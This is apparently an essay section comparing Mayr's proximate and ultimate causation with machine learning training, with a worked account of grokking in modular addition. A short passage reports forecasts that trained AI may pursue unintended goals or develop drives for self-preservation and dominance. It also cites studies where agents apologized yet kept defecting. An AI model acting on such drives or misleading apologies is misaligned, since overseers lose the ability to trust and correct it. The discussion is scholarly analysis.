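The evidence for these links is uneven. Germ-free mice given gut microbes from obese donors gained more fat than those given microbes from lean donors, which establishes the fast link in that row. Karmon and Pilpel offer the slow link for cancer as a possibility for discussion, and they note that the slow link for duplicated genes needs an additional assumption. They think molecular biologists tend to notice the fast direction first, perhaps because that is the direction they can test in a laboratory.

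The codon example also suggests that the slow link can depend on the fast one. Selection could favour efficient codons in heavily used genes only because codons already affected how efficiently a cell made the protein. A biologist therefore has to know something about the mechanism to explain the history, even though "how does it work?" and "how did it come about?" remain separate questions.

The two directions of causation are easy to tell apart when one takes hours and the other takes millions of years, but the gap is sometimes smaller. Svensson describes research on rapid evolution, in which genetic change alters the size of a population while population size is still altering selection. Some mathematical models work poorly in such cases because they assume a strict separation between ecological and evolutionary time. The two directions still differ, but they can no longer be told apart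 by their speed.

### Whether standard theory already covers these cases

Svensson accepts that reciprocal causation matters but denies that biologists have overlooked it. Ronald Fisher's 1930 account of the sex ratio already contains a feedback loop. If males are rare, each male has more offspring on average than each female, so parents who produce sons have more grandchildren. Sons then become more common, and the advantage disappears. Loops can also reinforce themselves. Predators of *Heliconius* butterflies learn to avoid the local warning pattern, so the most common pattern is the safest and becomes even more common. Biologists have studied similar feedback between predators and prey and between parasites and hosts for decades, often with paired equations like Lewontin's.

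Even Mayr did not consistently hold the one-way view. He elsewhere described behaviour as a pacemaker of evolution. When animals move into a new habitat or take up a new diet, they change the selection on their bodies, and other adaptations follow.

Laland and colleagues acknowledge this work but say that most of it tracks genes or population sizes and leaves out development. Svensson agrees that including development would bring new insights, but thinks biologists have seldom done so because such feedback is extremely hard to measure even among adults, not because of Mayr's dichotomy. The examples show that the dichotomy did not stop biologists from studying feedback loops. They are weaker evidence about why development received so little attention, since either a practical obstacle or a habit of thought would have produced the same gap.

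On developmental bias, Svensson's reply is more technical. Geneticists already measure how far traits vary together, and developmental bias can be the mechanism behind such correlations. Suppose the sizes of two neighbouring teeth each have a genetic variance of 1, in arbitrary units, and that shared regulation gives them a covariance of 0.9. If selection acts on the teeth with strengths β₁ and β₂, the standard equations for the change in each over one generation are

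Δ₁ = 1 × β₁ + 0.9 × β₂

Δ₂ = 0.9 × β₁ + 1 × β₂

If selection of strength 1 favours larger size in both teeth, each grows by 1.9 units. If selection of the same strength favours a larger first tooth and a smaller second one, the first grows by 0.1 units and the second shrinks by 0.1. The teeth change nineteen times as much in the first case, entirely because of the way their sizes vary together.

The philosopher Jun Otsuka generalized this kind of calculation in *Using causal models to integrate proximate and ultimate causation* (2014). Otsuka's method starts from a diagram of the proximate causes, with arrows from genes and environment to traits and from traits to reproduction, and derives how the population will evolve. In the simplest diagram, a genetic value *g* affects a trait with strength *a*, and the trait affects relative fitness with strength β. If offspring inherit *g* unchanged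 on average, selection shifts its mean by *a*β Var(*g*) in one generation. The trait then shifts by *a* times that amount:

Δ(trait) = *a*² β Var(*g*)

Here *a* describes development and β describes selection. If *a* doubles, the evolutionary response quadruples. "How does the trait develop?" and "why did it become common?" remain different questions, but answering the second requires a number that comes from answering the first. This counts against Mayr's exclusion of development, but not against the lean version of his distinction.

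Because the two quantities multiply, it makes little sense to ask how much of the change is due to development and how much to selection, just as nobody can say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. The philosopher Denis Walsh objects to such questions on more general grounds, and *Explanatory Domains and Reciprocal Causation* (Rama, 2024) builds on his objection.

### Individuals, populations and what can interact

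Rama adopts Ariew's distinction between causal explanations of individuals and statistical explanations of populations, and identifies two opposite ways of confusing them. The phylogeny fallacy is citing evolution to explain how a trait develops, for example by calling the trait innate, which leaves the developmental process unexplained. The ontogeny fallacy is offering an account of development in place of an evolutionary explanation.

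Rama argues that, on this view, talk of development interacting with evolution mixes the domains. In Rama's example, a cat climbs a lemon tree to reach the neighbour's cat, and kittens are a likely result. The cat interacts with the tree and the other cat, but not with natural selection. Reciprocal causation is therefore entirely proximate, and its effects on a population are statistical.

This solution implies that natural selection is not a cause. Hazelwood (2023), in *An Emerging Dilemma for Reciprocal Causation*, considers that untenable and looks for the mistake elsewhere. Nobody disputes the weak claim that organisms and environments affect each other. Hazelwood rejects the stronger claim, that the processes of niche construction and natural selection cause each other, because niche construction is part of selection and a part does not cause the whole it belongs to. For example, low-density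 cholesterol is part of total cholesterol, so raising it while holding the rest fixed raises the total, but nobody would call that one thing causing another. Similarly, when a beaver's dam makes some beavers fitter than others, the selection consists of the building and its effects on the beavers.

Hazelwood still counts niche construction as an evolutionary process, because it changes which traits become common. This correction does little to weaken the peacock and earthworm examples. The weak claim is enough to remove the third feature of the warbler's case, since Lewontin's second equation requires only that organisms alter their environment.

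### What both camps accept

Both sides keep the lean version of Mayr's distinction, and both agree that organisms alter their surroundings and so change later selection. Laland and colleagues grant that the peacock's loop can be described in Mayr's terms, as they did themselves. The two sides were close enough to write a joint appraisal, *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014). Vromen reports that the sceptics think only selection, drift, mutation and migration change gene frequencies directly, and that niche construction is one of many things that can influence those four.

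Vromen suggests that the camps may agree on the facts and disagree only about how much of the causal chain an ultimate explanation should include. That is plausible for human cooperation, but it fits developmental bias less well because the two sides make different predictions there.

Evidence that development changes which variants arise, or the order in which things happen, would help settle this dispute. Showing only that development is causally involved in evolution would not be enough. Scholl and Pigliucci point out that biochemistry is involved as well, so by that standard evolutionary theory would need to merge with biochemistry too. On the standard account, a new trait begins with a random mutation in one individual, is usually harmful, and spreads only if selection favours it. The developmental account holds that a new environment can produce a workable variant in many individuals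 at once, with genetic change following. Laland and colleagues think this happened as the house finch spread across North America, where mothers' responses to new conditions affected how their chicks grew and exposed genetic differences to strong selection. Dickins and Barton count such responses as proximate mechanisms and call the contrast between developmental bias and natural selection a misunderstanding.

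Sticklebacks offer a cleaner test. These fish colonized many lakes after the last ice age and repeatedly lost their pelvic girdle. Laland and colleagues suggest that one regulatory gene mutates unusually often, so that the same useful change arose independently in separate lakes. They concede that the colonists may instead have already carried the variant. DNA could help distinguish these explanations. An old variant should be much the same from lake to lake and present in the ancestral population, whereas new mutations in the same gene should differ in their details.

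## Which part of machine learning corresponds to evolution

Training can be compared to an individual animal's learning instead of to evolution. A network acquires its abilities during training, much as a gosling learns which animal to follow. Mayr treated learning as proximate because it is part of how one individual's program is carried out. People who apply biologists' questions to machines therefore disagree about how to classify training.

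### Three ways to draw the parallel

If training is the network's evolution, the network's life is a forward pass, or the series of forward passes that makes up a conversation. The weights then resemble inherited traits, since training fixes them before the conversation starts. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), a survey of methods that network researchers could borrow from neuroscience, describes similar work by McCoy and colleagues, who explain a language model's behaviour by its main training task, next-token prediction. When the model decodes a simple cipher, for instance, they ask which tokens its training text makes probable, rather than searching for an abstract cipher-decoding circuit. According to the survey, we should explain human cipher-solving differently, because humans have a very different evolutionary past.

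Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019), in *Machine behaviour*, treat training as development instead. They adapt Tinbergen's four questions to machines:

| Question | What it covers in a machine |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | The algorithm and the features of its surroundings that trigger a behaviour |
| Development | The engineers' design choices, the training data, and the machine's own experience |
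| Function | What the behaviour does for the people and institutions that use the machine, and so why such machines become common |
| Evolution | The history of earlier designs that developers copied, reused and modified |

For machines, developers and markets take the place of natural selection. A successful trading algorithm spreads when its programmers change employers or when rivals work out how it operates. Old choices also persist. Early microprocessor designs, for example, still influence modern computing. Rahwan and colleagues note that inheritance works very differently in machines, since one software update can improve millions of driverless cars at once.

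*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) draws a distinction between "nature" and "nurture" that also fits this view. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, by specifying its architecture, loss and learning rule. Lillicrap and Kording compare this code to what biology provides before an animal learns anything. The millions of weights that training produces are nurture, because most of the information in them comes from the data.

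One difficulty with treating training as development is that a model can inherit what an earlier model acquired in training. An animal's learning dies with it unless it can teach others, so biologists can separate development from evolution by asking what passes to offspring through the genes. Mayr thought the inheritance of acquired characteristics was "quite unthinkable" once one understood how DNA transmits information. Developers, however, routinely start a new model from the trained weights of an old one. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole trained models and their lineages as the things that evolve, and counts further training and distillation (training one model to imitate another) as reproduction. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces such family trees among about two million models on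 Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. Licence, language and task often stay the same from parent to child, and when they change, they tend to change in consistent directions.

The remaining option is to treat machine learning as several nested loops instead of looking for a single boundary. The innermost loop is adjustment within a conversation. The next is gradient descent, which sets the weights. Around that, engineers try a training method, inspect the resulting model and revise the method. The outermost loop is the market, in which companies keep, copy or abandon products. Each loop explains the starting conditions of the one inside it, so "proximate" and "ultimate" become relative terms, like "parent" and "child". Charlie Steiner suggested something similar in *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, an online exchange from May 2023. If future systems do a lot of meta-learning,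 meaning that training produces a system that itself learns, evolution might be a better comparison for the outer process than human learning.

### Why a chatbot apologizes

Chatbots often apologize. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) began a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that an earlier wrong answer had cost them 130 dollars. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and understood how frustrating this could be, although the conversation contained no earlier answer.

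A chatbot's apology after a complaint could have several causes. The weights turn the complaint in the input into an apology. The pretraining text contains many people apologizing after complaints, and Magnus and colleagues think that chatbots are simply echoing the kinds of things humans say. Graders may then have given apologetic answers higher scores during reinforcement learning. Finally, companies have a commercial reason to keep a design that apologizes well. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) consider effective apologies critical to keeping users' trust. They asked people to choose between pairs of chatbot apologies. After a biased answer, participants favoured apologies that acknowledged the emotional impact, but after a fabricated one they had no clear preference.

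Suppose that all of these causes contributed. The three ways of drawing the parallel would classify them as follows:

| Cause of the apology | Training as evolution | Training as development | Nested loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The complaint, and the weights that respond to it | Proximate | Proximate | Proximate |
| Apologies in the pretraining text | Ultimate | Proximate | Ultimate for the reply, proximate for the engineers' choice of method |
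| Graders' preference for apologetic answers | Ultimate | Proximate | Ultimate for the reply, proximate for the engineers' choice of method |
| Companies keeping designs that users trust | Background, like the seasons in the warbler's case | Ultimate | Ultimate for the training run |

The causal story is the same in every column, so no experiment on the chatbot could show that one column is correct. But the labels can mislead when someone draws a conclusion from them. Training helps to explain why the chatbot has a mechanism for apologizing, because a network with random weights can do very little until training gives it a mechanism. A gosling, by contrast, hatches with a working brain and a strong disposition to follow something. Someone who labels training as development, and accepts that development has no place in an ultimate explanation (Mayr's exclusion), would have to conclude that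 training cannot help to explain why the chatbot has the mechanism.

For this reason, training counts as an ultimate cause below, as in the original parallel. Developers' choices and market forces are also ultimate causes, but they are more remote, and naming them explicitly is clearer.

### The dispute over evolution as a model for training

Much of the argument about this comparison comes from people trying to predict what advanced AI will be like. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, rely on it in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that natural selection favoured reproduction yet produced people who use contraception, and infer that training a network for some outcome will not reliably produce a network that wants that outcome.

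Another forecast based on human evolution is the "sharp left turn". Human abilities grew enormously within a few thousand generations, while genes changed little. Some researchers expect a similar leap in AI systems, in which whatever training has built inside them suddenly improves much faster than training improves it. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that the human leap had a specific cause that AI training lacks.

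In most species, each generation learns a great deal, but that learning is lost when it dies. Evolution keeps only a slight shift in which genes are common. Human culture let each generation learn from the one before, which had a large effect because almost all learning had previously been lost. Pope illustrates the size of the effect with deliberately cautious figures. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution does.

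Developers put most of their computing power into training one large model and keep what it learns. A process like evolution would instead run billions of steps of learning, delete the result, make one small change to the design and start again. On this view, gradient descent corresponds to learning within a lifetime, and the search over designs, which would correspond to evolution, uses comparatively little computation.

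Pope makes a related objection to the argument from contraception. People today are new individuals whose brains learned from different experiences, so comparing them with ancestral humans means comparing two training runs of the same kind of system, rather than one trained system's behaviour in two settings.

These objections weaken the forecast of a sudden leap more than they weaken the general use of evolution as an example. A participant in *Natural selection vs gradient descent* grants that evolution illustrates some general points about learning perfectly well, such as that a system trained with a reward need not have that reward as its goal. But the participant thinks other examples would work as well, so that point does not depend on evolution.

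More recent work supports the claim that AI systems can pass on what they learn. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes AI agents that rewrite their own code, test the results and keep the successful changes for later generations. This could speed up progress considerably, and Pope had named AI contributions to AI research as one way progress might still accelerate quickly. But it would be a different process from the human one, and he expected it to be less abrupt.

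Yudkowsky and Soares also emphasize differences between natural selection and gradient descent. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on their book's website, they write that both "blindly adjust inner parameters" until the outward behaviour is right. But natural selection has to build a whole brain from a genome of about 750 megabytes, so it strongly favours simple solutions. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and genes that made them genuinely friendly were a simple way to achieve that. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly and can store a huge number of conversational patterns, so it has less need for such a shortcut. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that even a training environment just like our ancestors' would not produce the same values.

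They therefore use a similarity between evolution and training to argue that training may fail to instil the intended goals, and a difference to argue that it won't instil human kindness by the route evolution took. The two arguments are consistent, since they rely on different features of evolution. However, we can't use the comparison to determine which features carry over to networks. For that, we have to study gradient descent.

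### Selective breeding

Breeding may be a closer comparison than evolution in the wild, because breeders decide which animals reproduce. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has argued that competition between companies subjects AI systems to natural selection, which will give them drives for self-preservation and dominance. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich answer that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that it need not produce selfish creatures when people direct it. In *Will humanity be subjugated by superintelligent AIs*, Boudry offers animal domestication as a better analogy. People bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and might select AI systems for helpfulness in the same way.

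Whether that is reassuring depends on who selects. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. A company choosing between two versions of a chatbot resembles a breeder. Programs that copied themselves from computer to computer without permission would be closer to an ecosystem.

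Hendrycks and Boudry discuss competition among many AI systems, but the comparison with breeding also partly applies to a single training run. Developers choose the text and design the graders, as a breeder chooses which puppies to keep. The comparison fits less well for how improvements are produced. A breeder who wants a calmer dog has to wait for a calmer puppy to be born, while gradient descent calculates how to change every weight in the existing network.

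### Sorting a population and altering an individual

A warbler that migrates badly leaves fewer descendants, but natural selection does not make that bird better at migrating. Ordinary training differs because each update changes the same single network.

Lo and Zhao have a model that shows how much this can matter. Every generation faces one of two environments, and each individual takes one of two actions. Action *a* succeeds with probability *p*, and the other action succeeds the rest of the time. Individuals who choose wrongly leave no offspring. If the members of a lineage choose *a* with probability *f*, the lineage grows fastest in the long run when *f* = *p*. Otherwise the average loss in its logarithmic growth per generation is

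*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

Let *p* be 0.8, and suppose that most of the population has *f* = 0.5 while a rare lineage has the ideal value of 0.8. The formula gives a loss of about 0.19 for the majority, so the ratio of the rare lineage to the majority typically grows by about 21 per cent per generation. The rare lineage needs about 36 generations to make up half the population if it starts as one individual in a thousand, and about 72 if it starts as one in a million. If no individual starts with the ideal value, selection alone can never produce it.

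In what Lo and Zhao call Lamarckian evolution, individuals learn and their offspring inherit the result. If each generation closes half of the remaining gap, *f* rises from 0.5 to 0.65, then to 0.725, and reaches about 0.78 after four generations. This does not depend on how rare the ideal behaviour was at the start. Gradient descent resembles Lamarckian evolution in one respect, since each update starts from the weights the previous one left. Whether gradient descent also counts as selection in some broader sense is disputed, but classifying the causes does not require settling that dispute.

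The difference also affects what an ultimate explanation can explain. On Sober's view, which Witteveen defends, natural selection explains why a population consists of migrating warblers but never why a particular warbler migrates. A trained network, however, already existed before training with different weights, so its training history can explain why that particular network apologizes, not only why apologizing networks are common.

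### Designers and their purposes

Mayr excluded the question "what for?" from evolutionary biology and denied that organisms' adaptations come from any purpose of nature or God. But networks have makers with purposes. Rahwan and colleagues write that algorithms "have a designer with an objective in the background". The objective is also written down. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* contrasts this with neuroscience, where researchers have to work backwards from a brain region to something like its objective.

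The question "What for?" can therefore have a literal answer. Suppose a company instructs graders to favour answers that acknowledge mistakes, because it wants to keep customers' trust. If that instruction produced the chatbot's apologies, they are for keeping customers' trust in the same sense that a door handle is for opening a door. We could confirm this by reading the company's instructions and comparing checkpoints from before and after training on the graders' scores.

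But a designer's purpose for the system does not explain everything it does. If nobody gave such an instruction and the graders simply liked apologies, then training favoured apologies because of their effect on graders, without anyone intending it. If the habit came entirely from pretraining, it arose because predicting human text requires predicting apologies, not because apologies keep customers' trust. All three origins could contribute to a single chatbot's apologies.

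A behaviour can also have a purpose without achieving it. People usually expect an apology to come with an effort to do better. *From Apology to Action* (2026) tested language-model agents, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini, in repeated interactions where they could cooperate or defect, apologize, and pay compensation. An apology was weak evidence that the agent would cooperate afterwards, and both sides kept defecting after some apologies. Lo and Zhao prove a related result for systems that direct their own improvement. If such a system judges improvements by a wrong measure, searching through more variants only brings it to the wrong behaviour faster, even while its measured performance rises.

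Selecting for one trait can also bring others with it, as it does in mammal teeth. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), language-model agents answered arithmetic problems for a simulated market. New agents received altered copies of the successful agents' system prompts, the instructions given to a model before each task. Over time the agents developed undesirable traits that the market did not directly reward. To test whether selection was responsible, the experiment included a neutral condition in which prompts still varied and passed to new agents, but success did not affect which prompts spread. If a trait also became common there, it would be a product of how the prompts were rewritten, and it would be a mistake to look for a reason the market favoured it.

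## Modular addition explained by its mechanism and by its training

Modular addition wraps around, like the hours on a clock. A meeting that starts at ten and lasts three hours ends at one, because 10 + 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. Small networks can learn modular addition, and researchers have worked out almost completely how some of them do it. They have also followed the same networks through training, so we can compare a detailed explanation of how the mechanism works with a detailed explanation of why training produced it.

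In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, to add modulo 113. The network has an attention step, which combines information from the two inputs, followed by one basic layer of 512 neurons. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs and tested it on the rest. They used **weight decay**, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight stays large only if the gradient keeps restoring it.

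After about 1,400 epochs (passes through the training pairs), the network had memorized those pairs but still did badly on the others. Little visibly changed for thousands of epochs. Then, at around epoch 10,000, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Power, Burda and colleagues first described this delayed improvement, now called **grokking**, in *Grokking* (2022).

### How the network adds

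Nanda and colleagues found that the finished network adds numbers by adding angles:

1. It turns each input into sines and cosines at a few frequencies. At frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113. This places *a* at a point on a circle.
2. The attention step and the layer of neurons combine the two inputs, using the identities cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*). An angle that passes a full turn starts again from zero, which takes care of the wrapping around.
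3. For each candidate answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer.
4. The network adds up these values over its frequencies to give each candidate a score, and the highest score wins.

We can do 3 + 5 modulo 7 by hand, starting with frequency 1. The number 3 is at 154.3 degrees, so its cosine is −0.90 and its sine is 0.43. The number 5 is at 257.1 degrees, so its cosine is −0.22 and its sine is −0.97. The identities in step 2 give a cosine of 0.62 and a sine of 0.78 for the sum, which is the position of the number 1. The first row below shows the score of each candidate, cos(2π(8 − *c*)/7), and the second row shows the scores at frequency 2.

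| Candidate *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer, 1, scores highest by only 0.38. Adding the second frequency increases the margin to 1.60, because the next-highest candidates differ between the two frequencies. A second frequency matters much more modulo 113. At frequency 14, a candidate 8 away from the correct answer scores 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer. At frequency 35, the same candidate scores −0.990. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

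Step 2 requires multiplying cosines, and it is not obvious how a layer that adds its inputs and replaces negative results with zero could do that. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analyse a simpler network without attention. For the mathematics, they let each neuron square its input instead. The square of a sum contains a product:

(cos *A* + cos *B*)² = cos² *A* + cos² *B* + 2 cos *A* cos *B*

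Each neuron's output therefore contains the product along with unwanted terms. Different neurons shift the angles by different amounts, and in the trained network these shifts are spread evenly around the circle. When the network sums the neurons' outputs, the products reinforce each other and most of the unwanted terms cancel out.

### Testing the mechanism

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network uses the regular patterns in its weights by running ablations, in which they removed or replaced parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except those frequencies lowered the already tiny loss by 70 per cent, so the discarded part was mostly noise.

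Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing all 433 with the formula raised the loss by only 3 per cent and left accuracy unchanged. This is stronger evidence than deletion alone, which can show that the network needs a part but not that the proposed description captures what the part contributes.

### How training produced the circuit

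Nanda and colleagues then used what they knew about the finished network to study its checkpoints. They tracked two quantities. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five final frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the general circuit improves. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those five frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them. Together with the size of the weights, these divide training into three phases:

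| Phase | Epochs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | The network fitted the training pairs without using the five frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | The network came to rely on the five frequencies, while its ordinary training and test losses stayed flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | The memorized solution disappeared, the weights shrank sharply and the test loss fell |

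The sudden improvement on unseen pairs therefore came at the end of a gradual change. The general circuit had formed well before the improvement, but remnants of the memorized solution still caused wrong answers on those pairs.

Whether and when the networks generalized depended on regularization (a technique that discourages overfitting) and the amount of training data. Without weight decay or another suitable form of regularization, they memorized and never grokked. They generalized without a delay when trained on 60 per cent or more of the pairs, but had still not generalized after 40,000 epochs when trained on 10 or 20 per cent. Networks adding modulo 53 also failed to generalize at the original strength of weight decay, but succeeded when it was five times as strong. Nanda and colleagues suspect that because there are far fewer pairs modulo 53, memorizing them takes less weight, so weight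 decay has to be stronger to make the network generalize instead.

### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, developed this idea into a theory. They call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores from small weights. With weight decay, training in effect lowers the sum of two terms:

L(θ) = L_data(θ) + ½α‖θ‖²

The first term is the loss on the training pairs. The second is the penalty for large weights, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. Once the network gets every training pair right, it can still lower the first term by raising the scores of the correct answers, but this takes larger weights, which raise the second term. An efficient circuit lowers the first term more for the same penalty.

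As a simplified example, suppose correct answers need a score of 10, of which a general circuit supplies *g* and a memorizing circuit supplies *m*. Let the penalty be *g*² + 4*m*², so that memorizing incurs a larger penalty for the same score. Memorizing alone gives a penalty of 400. The lowest possible penalty is 80, at *g* = 8 and *m* = 2. Gradient descent can therefore keep reducing the penalty by shifting weight from the memorizing circuit to the general one, even though the network already answers every training pair correctly.

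Each additional training pair takes extra weight to memorize, whereas a general circuit already handles it. If the training set were small enough to reduce the 4 in the example to ¼, the best combination would become *g* = 2 and *m* = 8. The two circuits are equally efficient at a critical dataset size somewhere in between.

For the delay to occur, the general circuit must be slower to learn as well as more efficient. In a simple simulation by Varma and colleagues, the delay vanished when both circuits could be learned equally fast. They left open why the general circuit is slower in real networks.

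The theory led to four predictions, which they tested mainly on addition modulo 113:

- **Memorizing should become less efficient as the dataset grows.** Networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorize, needed larger weights to reach the same scores when there were more examples. Networks that relied on the general circuit did not.
- **A network should be able to lose the general solution.** Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned from every pair and continued training them on a small subset. Below a certain size of subset, accuracy on the remaining pairs collapsed to near zero. They call this "ungrokking".
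- **The strength of weight decay should not affect where ungrokking ends up.** The curves for different strengths overlapped almost perfectly.
- **Near the critical size, a network might settle on a mixture.** Of 200 runs, at least six ended with middling accuracy on unseen pairs. The theory allowed this outcome but did not require it.

Ungrokking is the most impressive of these results. The subset contained only correct sums that the network had already seen, so nothing in it contradicted the general solution. The network probably abandoned that solution because the smaller dataset changed which solution training favoured.

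The theory is incomplete, however, because grokking can happen without weight decay. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that grokked modular addition while their weights grew throughout training. This counts against any account that requires weights to shrink for grokking to occur. Varma and colleagues knew of earlier cases without weight decay, and suggested that some other tendency of gradient descent also favours the general circuit.

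*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) proposes a different role for weight decay. Once a network fits its training data, it can lower the loss by scaling up its weights, which makes its answers more confident without changing them. Eventually the numbers become so extreme that rounding errors bring learning to a halt. On this account, weight decay mainly prevents this scaling and the resulting rounding errors, which lets useful learning continue. That could explain why weight decay helps networks grok, but it does not obviously predict ungrokking. Weight decay may well play both roles.

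### Different contrasts for the two explanations

The mechanism and the training history explain different contrasts, so the two explanations do not compete. The mechanism explains why the network adds correctly while a copy with its five frequencies removed fails. Training history cannot explain that difference, because both copies share the same history. Weight decay and the amount of data help explain why this network has a general circuit while another, trained on fewer pairs, has only memorized. Describing how each finished network works would only restate that difference.

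We also cannot infer a network's training history from its mechanism. Nanda and colleagues found that networks trained on 60 per cent of the pairs, which never went through a long delay, used the same trigonometric method as networks that did go through one.

Inferring the mechanism from the training history is just as difficult. The efficiency theory requires a general solution that is efficient and slow to learn, but it doesn't require that solution to use sines and cosines. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking even in linear regression and other models that are not neural networks. Similarly, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that sines and cosines can represent modular addition, but that this does not imply training must find them. It tries to explain why training does find them by working out how the statistics of the training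 pairs shape the gradients.

The choice of frequencies needs another explanation. When Nanda and colleagues repeated their experiment from different random starting weights, the networks settled on different sets of frequencies, such as 2, 9, 19 and 31 in one and 40, 44 and 53 in another. A proof by He and colleagues shows that, in a simplified network, the frequencies compete within each neuron. The winner is the one that starts strongest and has the best-aligned angles. A neuron's frequency may therefore be an accident of history, like the pale feet of the island birds. The analogy may not be exact, since Varma and colleagues suspect that some sets of frequencies are more efficient than others.

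The two questions are different, but their answers overlap. A circuit's efficiency is a fact about how it works, and it also helps to explain why training produced that circuit. This counts against Mayr's exclusion, as Otsuka's calculation did in biology. Researchers also used the mechanism to discover how it developed. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, they typically derive measures such as the restricted loss from the mechanism of the trained network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

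### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks can learn modular addition in more than one way. They call the method of adding angles the **clock** algorithm. The **pizza** algorithm also places the two inputs on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can get the answer by finding which line the midpoint is closest to. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

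The pizza algorithm avoids multiplying the inputs, but it is less reliable for some pairs. The score of a candidate is

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

where the second factor is the clock's score and the first depends on how far apart the inputs are. For example, 4 + 4 and 2 + 6 both equal 1 modulo 7. At frequency 1, the clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 in both cases. The pizza gives it 1 for 4 + 4 but only 0.22 for 2 + 6, because 2 and 6 are nearly opposite each other and their midpoint lies close to the centre, where all the lines meet. Networks compensate by using several circles, since inputs that are opposite on one need not be opposite on another. In one pizza network, a single circle gave 33 per cent accuracy and three gave 91 per cent.

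Zhong and colleagues trained all their networks to add modulo 59. In one design the attention step was adjustable, and in the other it treated every input alike. When they isolated individual circles in a network of the second design, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. They then built networks between the two designs. As adjustable attention became more prominent, the networks switched from measuring as pizzas to measuring as clocks. Wider networks needed more of it before they switched. The task was the same throughout, so it could not explain the difference. (How architecture and the optimizer favour some solutions over others is a larger subject, taken up below.)

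Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that these are two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they examined networks from the earlier study and hundreds of new ones, grouping neurons by frequency rather than looking at them one by one. In both designs, the groups in the first layer arranged the pairs of inputs in a disc, as the pizza algorithm does. They conclude that a pure clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

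If they are right, the account of the original network needs correcting at step 2. The circles and the peak at the correct answer remain, but attention does less of the multiplying than Nanda and colleagues thought, and the layer of neurons does more. This is a strong challenge because it uses the same networks that had supposedly shown the difference. The measurements of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues do still show small but statistically clear differences between the two designs.

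*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a description that covers all of these networks. The algorithm it describes resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, neurons at one frequency narrow the answer to a group of candidates, and neurons at other frequencies narrow it further. The match is only approximate, because a prime such as 113 cannot be split into smaller factors.

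Whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm or two thus depends partly on how much detail the description includes. Similarly, a programmer might reasonably count two programs as the same or different if they carry out the same search but store their data differently.

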